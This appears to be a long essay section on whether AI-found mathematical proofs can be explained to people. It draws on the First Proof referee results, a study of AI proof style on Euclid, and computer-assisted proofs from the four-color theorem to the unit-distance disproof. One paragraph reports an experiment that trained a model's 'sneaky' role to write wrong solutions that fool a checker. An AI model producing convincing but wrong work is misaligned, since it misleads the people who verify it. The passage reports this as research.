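People chose the problems and built the systems, but nobody gave either system the argument or helped to explain it. ChatGPT received the same prompt for all ten problems, a request for a complete, rigorous proof with careful lemmas. The computability solution cost $13. An editor would have been wrong to take its clarity as evidence that a person had worked out the argument.

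But the referees knew that all the solutions came from AI systems, and the organizers did not mix in any written by people. So the referees' comments don't show whether they could have told AI solutions from human ones. They also rarely praised the writing, and repeatedly made the same complaint as Tao and Boldt, that the systems gave too much detail on routine steps and too little on hard ones.

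Some of the correct proofs might even have failed the text version. The editors rated ChatGPT's and Moonshot's solutions to a problem about lattices essentially flawless. ChatGPT's solution followed the same general strategy as the human proof but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", in one referee's words. A referee of Moonshot's solution found the technical arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that they were hard to check line by line.

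Clear writing can also hide a missing argument. Editors rejected ChatGPT's solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, although referees described it as generally lucid and readable. Instead of justifying the most important step, the solution gave a vague paragraph about standard arguments and cited well-known works that did not support the claim.

ProofCouncil's solution to the computability problem was correct, but its explanation was faulty. One referee found every technical detail correct but said a summary of the strategy in the middle of the proof was "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". Anyone who wants only a description of the central argument, as the Leiden Declaration suggests, would be relying on a passage like this one. A referee who knew the subject caught the mistake by comparing the summary with the proof.

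A person can contribute to a proof without the write-up showing it, as the solutions to one geometry problem illustrate. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had proved how short and wide a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. He then gave First Proof a variant of that problem, and three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. ProofCouncil reused his terminology and even his letter labels without citing him. An editor asking whether a person was behind the argument should have concluded that Schwartz was, but only someone who knew his paper could have recognized this.

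The systems got better at proving over the following months, but their writing remained uneven. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes a second round of blinded testing in October, in which referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. ProofCouncil, using newer models, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven without a harness. First Proof (2026) reports that exposition was still generally weak, and that a third of ProofCouncil's responses received negative average scores for it. At least two of those responses must have been correct, since ProofCouncil failed only one problem.

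*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil also received full marks for exposition on four submissions. The organizers had changed both the problems and the scoring, so we can't compare the two rounds to tell how fast machine writing is improving. But the October scores make it harder to dismiss the few good write-ups from June as flukes.

### Can readers recognize a machine's style?

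An editor might still hope to recognize a machine's proof from its style. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such a style using Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek textbook whose 465 propositions build on one another. They asked AI models to prove every proposition again, using only Euclid's definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. Li and colleagues then compared the results with Thomas Heath's English translation.

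They compared which earlier statements the proofs cited, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of statements both proofs cite divided by the number at least one cites. For example, if one proof cites propositions 1, 2 and 3 and another cites 2, 3 and 4, they share two out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. The average similarity was about 0.68 between proofs from two runs of Claude Opus, and about 0.37 between a Claude Opus proof and the one in Heath's edition.

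The AI proofs relied more on basic material. About 40 percent of Claude Opus's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 percent in Heath. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". For one proposition about ratios, Heath's proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier propositions, while the AI model checked the claim directly from the definition of proportion. The two proofs had no citations in common.

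Some of this difference probably comes from how the study counted citations. The models had to list everything they used, whereas Heath's edition often leaves definitions and assumptions unstated. An AI judge, whose work two human experts partly checked, found that about 68 percent of the final Claude Opus proofs followed the same logical path as Heath's, with either more or less detailed citations. Only about 27 percent took a different path. However, the AI proofs also reached further back in the book when Li and colleagues counted only citations to other propositions, which is harder to explain by the counting method.

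The lack of other human proofs is a bigger problem. The 0.68 figure comes from comparing one model with itself, and the 0.37 figure from comparing it with a single book. Two mathematicians who rewrote Euclid independently might agree with each other, or with Heath, no more often than the model did. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they need proofs by more people. Their results show that the models have consistent habits, but an editor would also need to know that people seldom share those habits.

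The models also differed from one another. GPT-6 Astra took a different route from Heath in 161 proofs, while Claude Fable did so in only 34. Proofs averaged 314 words in Heath, 375 in GPT-6 Astra and 702 in Claude Fable. An editor who had learned to spot Fable's long proofs could easily miss one from GPT-6 Astra.

Li and colleagues tried to get a more human style from GPT-6 Astra by telling it to prefer well-established propositions, but its choices hardly changed. They suggest that training on human proofs might work better, but they did not try it. They also think constant references to distant, basic material make AI proofs harder to read, which is plausible, but they did not test this with readers. An author can remove many of these habits by rewriting the proof, so even a reliable detector would mainly catch people who paste in a machine's text unchanged.

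### Text that is too polished

Clear writing is not always the best to learn from. Tao argues that a proof can be "too slickly written", so that the hard steps look as easy as the rest. Human-written proofs usually show some "natural friction" in the hard parts. For example, the author may apologize for a clumsy argument, prove an unusually careful lemma or have obviously rewritten a paragraph several times. These signs help readers see where to slow down. An AI system that polishes the text may leave a proof that is "easy to read and hard to learn from", because it may remove the friction along with the typos.

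Tao's example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers, and eventually he sought them out. An editor who judged Bourgain's page only by how easy it was to follow might have wrongly sent it back, and in this case readers would have lost something too.

Friction may be a better sign of human work than clarity is, but only while authors have no reason to fake it. If editors started to reward it, people could ask an AI system to add an apologetic remark before each difficult lemma. Tao recommends friction because it helps readers, not as a test of authorship.

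Developers can also train AI systems to write more clearly. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school-level mathematics problems. They found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained small models to judge whether solutions were correct, and used these judges to train a larger model in two roles. In the "helpful" role it had to write correct solutions that the judge would accept, and in the "sneaky" role it had to write wrong ones that the judge would mistake for correct.

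Training against a machine judge gradually made the helpful solutions easier for people with limited time to check, but training a model to be convincing also made mistakes in the sneaky solutions harder for them to spot. Checking a school problem is very different from understanding a research paper, but the experiment is still a reason to doubt that people will remain the only ones who can write mathematics clearly.

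### Will good provers become good explainers?

Doğan, replying to the Fields Medalists in Proofs and Prompts, asks why we should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without also becoming good at explaining them. If that assumption is wrong, editors will soon be able to infer almost nothing from a clear write-up about whether a person contributed.

William Farmer, a computer scientist at McMaster University, thinks software can fairly easily turn a formal proof into English sentences, but the result would still be written to certify the theorem and not to communicate its ideas (Farmer 2026, *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*). He thinks mathematicians need "autoexplanation", the automatic translation of a formal proof into one that communicates. He expects this to remain much harder, because it would take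 a deep understanding of both the surrounding mathematics and the intended readers. In his view, explaining a proof effectively to a person "requires human creativity and intelligence".

Farmer gives good reasons why explaining is difficult, but they don't show that only a person can do it. An AI system might also learn what a particular group of readers knows. Farmer has an interest in the answer, because he makes the argument while considering whether language models will make his own approach to formal mathematics obsolete. The best write-ups in First Proof count against a strong form of his claim, though they were short and the readers were experts. The systems were also explaining arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, which is probably easier than extracting the ideas from millions of lines of Lean.

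First Proof doesn't clearly support Doğan either, because in October the system that was best at proving still wrote badly much of the time. Tao suggests a reason when he calls exposition a much "fuzzier" target than verification. A developer can reward a model every time Lean accepts its proof, but no comparable program can tell whether a reader has understood. Still, AI systems that write well only some of the time can undermine the text version as a test, since an author can ask for ten drafts and submit the best.

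If Doğan's suspicion proved right, readers would benefit from good explanations of many more proofs. Only people who use those explanations to judge the author would be worse off.

### Questioning the author

The person version seems to avoid these difficulties, since Vera can't answer questions about a proof she has never studied. An examiner might ask her whether n⁵ − n is also always a multiple of 6. She may not know how to start if she only pasted in her paragraph, but if she understands it, she will see that this expression is the same three consecutive factors multiplied by n² + 1, so the answer is yes.

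In the Korean news report *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), the mathematician Sang-il Oum describes a growing number of papers by people outside mathematics who used a language model to build a counterexample to some small problem. He says they often don't understand the content, and their papers are often very uncomfortable to read. A few minutes of questions should expose most of those who don't understand their own papers, even if a better model had written the text.

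Questions can also reveal errors that smooth writing hides. In June, ChatGPT gave a seemingly complete solution to a First Proof problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation. The solution used a published theorem as if it held everywhere, but the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the mistake. An author who had to defend that step to a specialist would have been much more likely to find it.

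But if Vera has studied the machine's argument for a week, she can answer all the examiner's questions as well as if she had found it. Questioning tests whether she understands the proof now, and people can come to understand a proof in many ways. Oum and Jim Geelen both wrote explanations of OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture and could presumably answer questions about it, although neither found it. First Proof's referees learned unfamiliar arguments well enough to find gaps in them, and in one case worked out some ideas for filling a gap that ProofCouncil had left.

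Doctoral examiners face a similar limitation. They can test whether candidates know what is in their theses, but a candidate who has thoroughly studied someone else's argument may do very well in the exam.

An examiner could also ask about the search for the proof, which someone who had only read the finished version wouldn't know about. For example, Sucharit Sarkar of UCLA, who contributed the topology problem to First Proof, said that he and his coauthors took about an hour to prove that the spaces they had defined always have a certain simple property. They then spent two or three hours trying to prove a stronger property before they looked for a counterexample, which they found immediately.

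Such stories are weak evidence, though. A dishonest author can invent one or take one from the AI system's transcript, and an honest author may have forgotten the details or had the idea all at once. If the examiner emails the questions, the author can ask an AI system to answer them.

Questioning can also fail people who did contribute, especially when several people have worked together. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti contributed the heat equation problem, which had taken them four to five weeks. Mattingly wrote that they had needed the right mix of people, because some had the main idea of the proof and others knew how to establish the estimates it required. An examiner who asked one of them to explain every step might have failed someone who was essential to the proof. Questioning the authors together would avoid this, but an author who had contributed nothing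 could then stay quiet. Nervous people and those answering in a second language may also do badly even if they understand the mathematics.

To measure these errors, examiners would have to question people who had found a proof and others who had spent a few weeks studying it, without knowing which were which. First Proof's contributors and referees would be good candidates for this trial. If the examiners could not distinguish the two groups, the person version would still be a reasonable test of understanding, but hiring committees would have to stop using it as evidence of discovery.

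### Explaining as a contribution

Supporters of the person version can reply that Vera contributes when she studies a machine's proof and explains it. If so, her paper isn't a false pass. Han Woo Park, a social scientist at Yeungnam University, takes a similar view in the report by 정. He argues that an AI system's result can be part of research if people verify, interpret and revise it and take final responsibility for it.

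This is a good reply when the machine's proof needs a lot of explaining. A referee of one of ProofCouncil's solutions in June thought that its approach was correct but that only a few experts could understand it as written. The referee estimated that such an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it and fix all the issues. A mathematician who did that work would give other readers a clearer proof than the AI system had provided, and would deserve credit for it.

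The reply is weaker when the machine's text is already good. If Vera merely rewords a clear paragraph, she meets the human-written version of the requirement without helping anybody, and she may introduce mistakes. As machine exposition improves, more human write-ups could end up like this. People could still contribute by connecting the result to other work or finding a better proof, but a clear paper in their own words wouldn't be enough to show an editor that they had.

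Explaining a proof is also a different skill from finding one. A department looking for a teacher might reasonably prefer Vera, who explains proofs well, to someone who finds proofs but can't explain them. If the department wants someone who can come up with new arguments, her paper will mislead the hiring committee unless she says where the argument came from. She could simply write, "An AI system found this proof, and I checked it and rewrote it." But if the committee gave no credit for explanation, she would have a reason to leave that sentence out.

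## Who must be able to follow the explanation, and how far?

Anyone who remembers school algebra can follow Vera's proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 6. Few people can follow a typical research paper, and some computer-assisted proofs have steps that nobody has gone through. So a demand for a "human-understandable" argument is incomplete until somebody specifies which humans must understand it, and how well. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about this since 1976, when a computer helped prove the four-color theorem.

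### What the computer checked in 1976

Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852, while coloring a map of the counties of England, that four colors seemed to be enough. Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof in 1879. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), the proof was convincing, and mathematicians accepted it for over a decade. According to Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016), Percy Heawood refuted Kempe's proof in 1890, though some of its ideas reappeared in the eventual proof.

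That proof, by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, has the same general shape as the proof of an easier theorem, that six colors are always enough. The easier proof starts from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbors. Suppose some maps needed more than six colors, and pick one with as few countries as possible. Let a neighbor absorb the country that has at most five neighbors. The new map has one country fewer, so six colors are enough for it. Now restore the missing country. Its neighbors use at most five colors, which leaves a sixth for it, so the original map didn't need more than six.

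This argument needs only one arrangement, a country with at most five neighbors. Every map contains it, and anyone who can color the smaller map can color the original. No argument this simple works with four colors, so Appel and Haken compiled a long list of more complicated arrangements. They showed that every map contains at least one of them and had a computer check that a coloring of a smaller map always leads to a coloring of the original. Tanswell and Berg give the number of arrangements as 1,482, while Yu and Jia (2025) give 1,936 in *Truth Without Comprehension*. The checks took more than 1,200 hours of computing, according to *The Four Color Theorem* (2009).

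The two published papers fill 139 journal pages, and the bibliography at Celebratio Mathematica also lists a supplement on microfiche. Neither the papers nor the supplement included the whole calculation. Gamburd quotes Haken telling a congress in Helsinki two years later that the computer could print the complete proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko wrote in 1979 that "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT", the four-color theorem, and that probably none ever would. He wanted proofs to be surveyable, and this one was too long for anyone to take in. In his view, Appel and Haken had filled a gap in their proof with a computer experiment, so mathematicians knew the theorem the way scientists know a laboratory result.

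Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary proofs also depend on experience. People have to trust that they did a long hand calculation correctly, and they make more mistakes than computers do. Tanswell and Berg are not sure that 1,482 cases are too many for a patient person, since the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. But one case can be far longer than a level of a game, because a ring of 14 countries around an arrangement can be colored in almost 200,000 essentially different ways, and someone has to deal with all of them.

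The part of the proof done by hand was also hard to trust. Appel and Haken used 487 rules to show that every map contains an arrangement from their list. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) reports that apparently nobody had ever independently checked those rules in full. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and colleagues found a proof with only 32 rules and supplied files that let a computer check them in a few minutes. This simplification led to full acceptance, according to *Four and More Colors of Mathematics* (2023), even though it gave the computer more of the work. In 2004 Georges Gonthier put the whole proof into a proof assistant.

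These are good answers to doubts about whether the theorem is true, but they don't explain why four colors are enough. Secco and Pereira (2017) note in *Proofs Versus Experiments* that some mathematicians had criticized the proof for its apparent lack of structure. Robin Thomas, who had helped find the shorter proof, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) that the result was "not yet fully understood".

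### The Kepler conjecture

Kepler's conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that, like Appel and Haken's, relied heavily on computing. The *Annals of Mathematics* had referees study it for several years and eventually accepted only the part that did not use a computer (Easwaran 2009, *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*). The journal also adopted a policy of considering computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems.

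Hales responded by leading the Flyspeck project, which finished a formal proof in 2014. Yu and Jia report that an argument of a few hundred printed pages became about half a million lines of code, which the proof assistant expanded into hundreds of millions of elementary steps. They suggest a generous reading speed of a thousand steps an hour. At that speed, someone reading 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years for every hundred million steps.

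No one is going to read the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture step by step, but people can explain Hales's strategy to one another, which is enough for Gamburd. Whether people can follow the proof therefore depends on whether "follow" means going through each step or knowing the strategy.

### Levels of understanding

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, discusses an old theorem that shows how many things "understanding a proof" can mean. The number 5 is a sum of two squares, 2² + 1², and so is 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 8² + 1². This always happens, because of the formula

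(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

A reader can follow each step of the proof by multiplying out both sides and seeing that they match. Avigad points out that the result remains mysterious, because the formula seems to come from nowhere.

Someone who can state the strategy knows where the formula comes from. Let i be a number whose square is −1. Then a² + b² equals (a + bi)(a − bi), a number multiplied by its mirror image. If we multiply two such products, we again get a number multiplied by its mirror image, and hence a sum of two squares. That number is (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, so the formula squares ac − bd and ad + bc.

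A reader who understands more can say why the assumptions are needed. For example, the product of two sums of two squares is always a sum of two squares, but this fails for sums of three squares. Both 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are sums of three squares, but their product, 15, isn't.

Finally, a reader may be able to reuse the idea. If we replace i with a number whose square is −2, the same argument works for numbers of the form a² + 2b². For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², so their product must also have that form, and it does, since 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

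People who ask for an explanation of an AI proof want different levels of understanding. Etingof wants students to be able to explain everything in a write-up, including every step. The Leiden Declaration's "descriptions of central arguments" would need to cover only the strategy. The expert-level talk Tao wants would cover the strategy and probably the role of the main assumptions. Thurston cared most about whether other people could reuse the ideas.

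People do not always reach these levels in order, either. Many mathematicians can state and reuse the idea of a proof whose details they have never checked. Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, would say that such a person understands the proof in part. They define understanding a proof as rationally reconstructing its plan, which they picture as a tree with the theorem at the top, intermediate goals branching out below it, and individual deductions at the ends of the branches. The reader has to see how each goal splits into smaller ones and work out why somebody would split it that way. They quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that most readers want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

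By this definition, someone fully understands a proof only after reconstructing the entire tree. Hamami and Morris accept that mathematicians rarely do so. They propose measuring understanding by the share of the plan a person has reconstructed, perhaps with extra weight for difficult decisions, and they say that how much is enough depends on the context. They also think people can understand an AI system's proof by treating it as if a rational planner had produced it, whether or not one did.

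They class the abilities to justify each inference to a skeptic and to generalize a theorem with verifying a proof, though other people would call these abilities understanding. Avigad defines understanding more broadly, as the abilities that let someone reason successfully. His definition is less tidy but more useful for writing a rule, because an editor can ask an author to do something specific, such as give an example that shows what goes wrong without an assumption.

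### Which readers?

Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion just by considering each of the steps. The expert doesn't need to trust whoever supplied the proof, or know who found it or how. A journal that adopted this threshold would require authors to supply every step that a specialist couldn't fill in, but it wouldn't require anyone to see why the theorem is true, so the multiplied-out proof about sums of squares would pass.

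How much authors could leave out would depend on which specialists had to follow the explanation. Easwaran suggests that a set theorist might accept that a claim follows from "a straightforward application of the Axiom of Choice", while a number theorist might want to see the details. He also thinks transferability matters only because mathematicians work in a community. If authors publish their whole arguments, later readers with stricter standards can find old mistakes.

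Easwaran considers computer proofs a borderline case. A reader can study the program, run it again and inspect any part of its reasoning, but has to rely on a machine for the rest. He offers transferability mainly as a description of what mathematicians accept, which critics dispute. His main example of a proof that isn't transferable is a random test of whether a number is prime. Jackson (2009) argues in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that such tests meet any suitable version of the definition. Don Fallis argues in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the benefits of transferability do not explain why mathematicians completely reject these tests.

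*Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (De Toffoli, 2021) replaces "convincing" with "shareable" in Tymoczko's conditions. An argument is shareable if people with the right training could grasp its content and supposed correctness from some presentation of it. No single person has to grasp all of it, so a group can divide up a proof such as the classification of finite simple groups. The trained readers don't have to exist yet. De Toffoli gives the example of Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces, which other mathematicians needed to prepare for, and suggests that Shinichi Mochizuki's disputed argument for the abc conjecture in number theory may be another.

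De Toffoli has good reason to be permissive, because a brilliant, isolated mathematician's proof should still count as a proof even if nobody else has the background to read it. But an editor needs referees who can read the proof now. If journals required only shareability, an author could always say that the right readers would come along later.

Gamburd prefers a more practical test, which counts a proof as fully legible if someone can explain the gist in half an hour of ordinary speech. His example is a telephone call in which Tristan Buckmaster told Tao the main ideas of his work with Alpöge on the fluid equations. Half an hour was enough because the listener was Tao, and most mathematicians would have needed much longer. A fairer test would give a specialist in the area who hasn't worked on the problem as much time as a referee normally has.

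### Why 7,825?

Some results are harder to judge because people fully understand the method but still can't say why the answer is what it is. A small puzzle shows how this can happen. The task is to color the numbers from 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one color (a and b may be equal). If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. Since 1 + 4 = 5 and 1 + 3 = 4, both 5 and 3 must be blue. But then 2 + 3 = 5 is entirely blue. The same argument works with the colors swapped, so the task is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 4 can be colored this way, with 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue.

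With five colors instead of two, one can color the numbers up to 160 but no further. Yu and Jia report that the computer proof of this takes up 2 petabytes, or 2 million gigabytes. That is too long for anyone to read, whereas the proof for two colors, a nearly identical question, takes only a few lines.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a similar problem about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with 3² + 4² = 5². They proved that one can color each number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue without making any triple all one color, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The result is called the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem, after the logic of true and false statements they used to prove it.

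Their method is easy to describe. Each number gets a statement that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple adds the conditions that at least one of its numbers is red and at least one is blue. A program called a SAT solver then searches for a coloring that satisfies all the conditions. It splits the problem into cases by guessing the colors of some numbers, works out which other colors each guess forces, and abandons a case when it reaches a contradiction. For the numbers up to 7,825, every case ends in a contradiction. The record of this search is about 200 terabytes, and Yu and Jia report that checking it still takes about two days on a modern computing cluster.

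Within this range, 7,825 belongs to exactly seven triples and is the largest number in each. One of them is 625, 7,800 and 7,825. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that in every acceptable coloring of the smaller numbers, the other two members of one of these triples are both red, and the other two members of another are both blue.

That is a clearer statement of the theorem but not an explanation. Seven is not a large number of triples, since 5,525 is the largest member of 22 and the problem can still be solved at that point. The solver established what happens to the seven pairs by eliminating cases, and nobody has found another reason. Tanswell and Berg make a similar observation about Sudoku. A computer search has shown that a puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution, but the search doesn't help people understand why the number is 17.

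The definitions from philosophy lead to different conclusions about the triples proof. A mathematician could reconstruct the top of its plan in an afternoon, but nobody will look at most of the cases that make up the tree. Under Hamami and Morris's measure, people understand almost none of the proof if every branch counts equally, and much more of it if the hard decisions count most. For Easwaran it would be another borderline case. De Toffoli's idea of dividing up the work is also hard to apply, because 200 terabytes is 100 billion pages at 2,000 characters a page. If 100,000 mathematicians shared the pages and each read five a day, they would need more than 500 years.

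Most mathematicians would probably agree that Heule, Kullmann and Marek explained their work properly. They could say what question they had turned the problem into, why the search was exhaustive and how other people could check it. An explanation requirement that excluded their result for lacking a deeper reason would be too strict, because such a reason may not exist. A sensible rule would require authors to explain their strategy and say honestly which parts rest on calculation alone. It shouldn't allow them to present a description of the search as a reason why the number is 7,825.

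### No guarantee of a short explanation

Some theorems have no short proof. To see why, consider a formal system in which a program can check any proposed proof, such as standard set theory. Suppose somebody had a formula that used the number of symbols in a statement to calculate a limit on proof length, and every theorem with that many symbols had a proof within the limit.

A program could then decide whether any statement was a theorem. It would count the symbols in the statement, calculate the limit on proof length, and check every string of symbols up to that length. The statement would be a theorem if and only if one of those strings was a proof of it. The search would take impractically long, but it would always finish.

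Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof in a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic. So for any limit on proof length that a program can calculate from the length of a statement, such as a thousand times that length or ten to the power of that length, some theorem has no proof within the limit.

Proofs in ordinary prose have the same problem. Suppose a program could convert every complete prose proof into a formal one. If there were a formula for the maximum length of those prose proofs, the program could try every text up to that length and again decide which statements were theorems. People can still write a short account of a theorem whose proofs are all long, but the account must leave out part of the argument or assume something the formal system does not.

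An extra assumption can make a short explanation possible when every proof without it is enormously long. In a formal system of arithmetic, logicians can write a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof shorter than a trillion symbols". A proof that short would make the statement false, so the system would have proved something false. If the system is reliable, then, the statement is true and every proof of it in the system is enormously long. One such proof goes through all the shorter strings and confirms that none of them proves the statement. Yet a reader can understand why the statement is true from this paragraph, by assuming that the system is reliable, which the system cannot prove about itself.

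This argument shows only that theorems without short proofs exist somewhere among infinitely many statements, most of which nobody would think to ask about. It doesn't show that the Riemann hypothesis, or any other theorem mathematicians care about, is one of them. Yu and Jia find it "plausible" that AI provers are already producing proofs that no one can substantially shorten, but they give no evidence for this. One reason to doubt it is that a system that stops as soon as a proof assistant accepts its proof doesn't have to find a short one. Avigad also mentions results showing that proofs can be made much shorter by adding definitions and lemmas, which automated searches have often been bad at finding.

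When an AI system produces a proof of millions of lines, mathematicians can't tell whether a short explanation exists. In principle they could test every text of up to a hundred pages, but there are far too many. This is a problem for a rule that makes the community wait for a short explanation, since there may not be one. It is less of a problem for a rule that requires authors to explain the strategy and lets them refer to a checked proof for the rest.

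### Clear accounts with missing steps

If authors may leave out steps, they can write a clear explanation that omits the steps the proof depends on. Kempe's flawed proof was clear enough to persuade mathematicians for eleven years. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and within months somebody found a significant gap. De Toffoli recounts that Wiles needed a year of intense work with Richard Taylor to repair it. In the meantime, someone who knew only the overall strategy could have given an informative talk about the proof without being able to tell that it failed.

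Hamami and Morris's picture of the tree helps explain why this happens. Readers have to ignore details to see the main branches, but a single bad deduction at the end of a branch can ruin the proof. Errors may therefore be hardest to notice in the accounts that show the plan best.

A checked proof removes much of this danger. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) distinguish a proof's formal correctness from its epistemic value, or how well it serves the purposes mathematicians use proofs for. An author could rely on the formal proof for correctness and on the prose for much of the rest, but only if the prose describes the argument that the proof assistant checked.

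The standard view of rigor, as *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019) calls it, is that a prose proof is rigorous if and only if someone can routinely translate it into a formal one. An editor could test a proof this way by giving an AI system the prose alone and seeing whether it produces a checked formal proof. But a good enough system might fill gaps in the prose on its own, much as ChatGPT corrected the faulty factorization that Bastounis and colleagues gave it. As AI systems get better at proving theorems, their success will reveal less about the prose.

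A safer approach is to link the prose and the formal proof part by part. Hamami and Morris define a part of a proof as one branch of the tree with everything below it. In practice, this often corresponds to a lemma. They use the theorem that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n, which has a proof in two parts:

- If n is even, then n = 2k for some k, and n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 3k).
- If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1 for some k, and n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 5k + 2).

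Suppose the formal proof has a lemma for each case and a final step that combines them. The author labels each paragraph of the explanation with the name of the matching lemma. A person then checks that the paragraph and the lemma make the same claim under the same assumptions. Software can list the lemmas that the final step uses, so if the explanation left out the odd case, the list would include a lemma with no matching paragraph. The author may still leave a routine calculation to the computer, but has to mark where.

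Many Lean projects already work from a blueprint, a prose document that links each definition and lemma to its Lean counterpart. Software uses the links to draw a chart of which results depend on which. People usually write the blueprint first, as a plan for the formal proof. For an AI system's proof, they would have to write it from the finished code, which may not be divided into lemmas that mean anything to a person.

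For proofs too large to link completely, Yu and Jia propose showing readers the upper branches of the tree, with a cryptographic hash in place of each lower branch. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Readers could therefore be sure that nobody had altered the hidden parts since the author published the summary, but not that the summary described those parts accurately. Yu and Jia would also limit how far a summary's meaning may differ from the full proof's, but they admit that there is no standard measure of this difference. Their proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has shown that it works on a large proof.

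Links between lemmas don't guarantee that the reasoning in a paragraph is right. In the example from Bastounis and colleagues, the prose and the Lean code reached the same true conclusion, so a link between the two statements would have looked fine. To catch the error, the author would have had to link the factorization too, which Lean would have rejected. More links catch more errors but take more work, so it makes sense to concentrate them on the new and difficult steps.

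Sometimes the best explanation of why a theorem is true comes from a different proof. For example, n² + 3n equals n(n + 3), and n and n + 3 differ by 3, so one of them must be even, which makes their product even. This argument is clearer than the proof with two cases, but it doesn't describe that proof. An author who prefers it should say so and, if the theorem matters enough, have a proof assistant check it too.

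## Does human understanding follow a machine proof?

An explanation requirement does little harm if people soon explain the proofs that machines find, and more if explanations take years. If nobody ever explains a result, the version of the requirement that makes results wait for an explanation keeps it out of mathematics permanently. AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems between May and December 2026, so there is now a short record to examine.

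### The unit-distance disproof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Square grids give many such pairs. On a grid with lines 1/5 apart, a point in the middle has 12 neighbors at distance 1, four along the grid lines and eight more because (3/5)² + (4/5)² = 1. With lines 1/65 apart, it has 36. But a finer grid also takes more points to cover the same area, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any fixed exponent c above 1, such as 1.001, he expected every large enough set of n points to have fewer than n^c such pairs.

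On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the write-up using Codex, the company's coding tool. A companion paper by nine mathematicians, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), gives a shorter proof and includes personal comments.

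The points of a grid can be written as numbers a + bi, where i² = −1. The prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is one of the 12 steps of length 1. Erdős got more steps by using more primes, such as 13 and 17. The model's main idea was to keep the primes fixed and replace the numbers a + bi with larger and larger number systems, in which a single prime splits into more and more factors. The number of steps of length 1 then grows fast enough to exceed Erdős's limit.

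The model's proof was correct, and Arul Shankar, one of the nine, thought it was quite well written, but his colleagues still found a lot to add. Will Sawin noticed that the argument needs only one prime, where the model had used many. The group traced the main ideas to earlier work by several number theorists, and Melanie Matchett Wood complained that the AI text did not cite this work properly. They also calculated how far their argument beats Erdős's limit, and got an exponent of 1 followed by a decimal point, 37 zeros and a 6. A week after the announcement, Senger (2026) reported in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Sawin had already raised the exponent to 1.014114.

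Sawin also worked out why people had missed the idea. If you replace the numbers a + bi with any other single number system of the right kind, you get exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that a whole sequence of systems would do better. He then tried the method on two related problems and found serious obstacles in both. Asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, Thomas Bloom's own answer was "a moderated yes". Number theory turned out to be more relevant to such questions than they had suspected, but the disproof introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

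Together, the two documents met all four versions of the requirement on the day of release. That was possible because OpenAI had shown the proof to experts first. For example, two of its researchers asked Daniel Litt to check it, and he soon became convinced it was right. The companion paper cites a web page consulted on May 9, which suggests that work on the paper began at least 11 days before the release.

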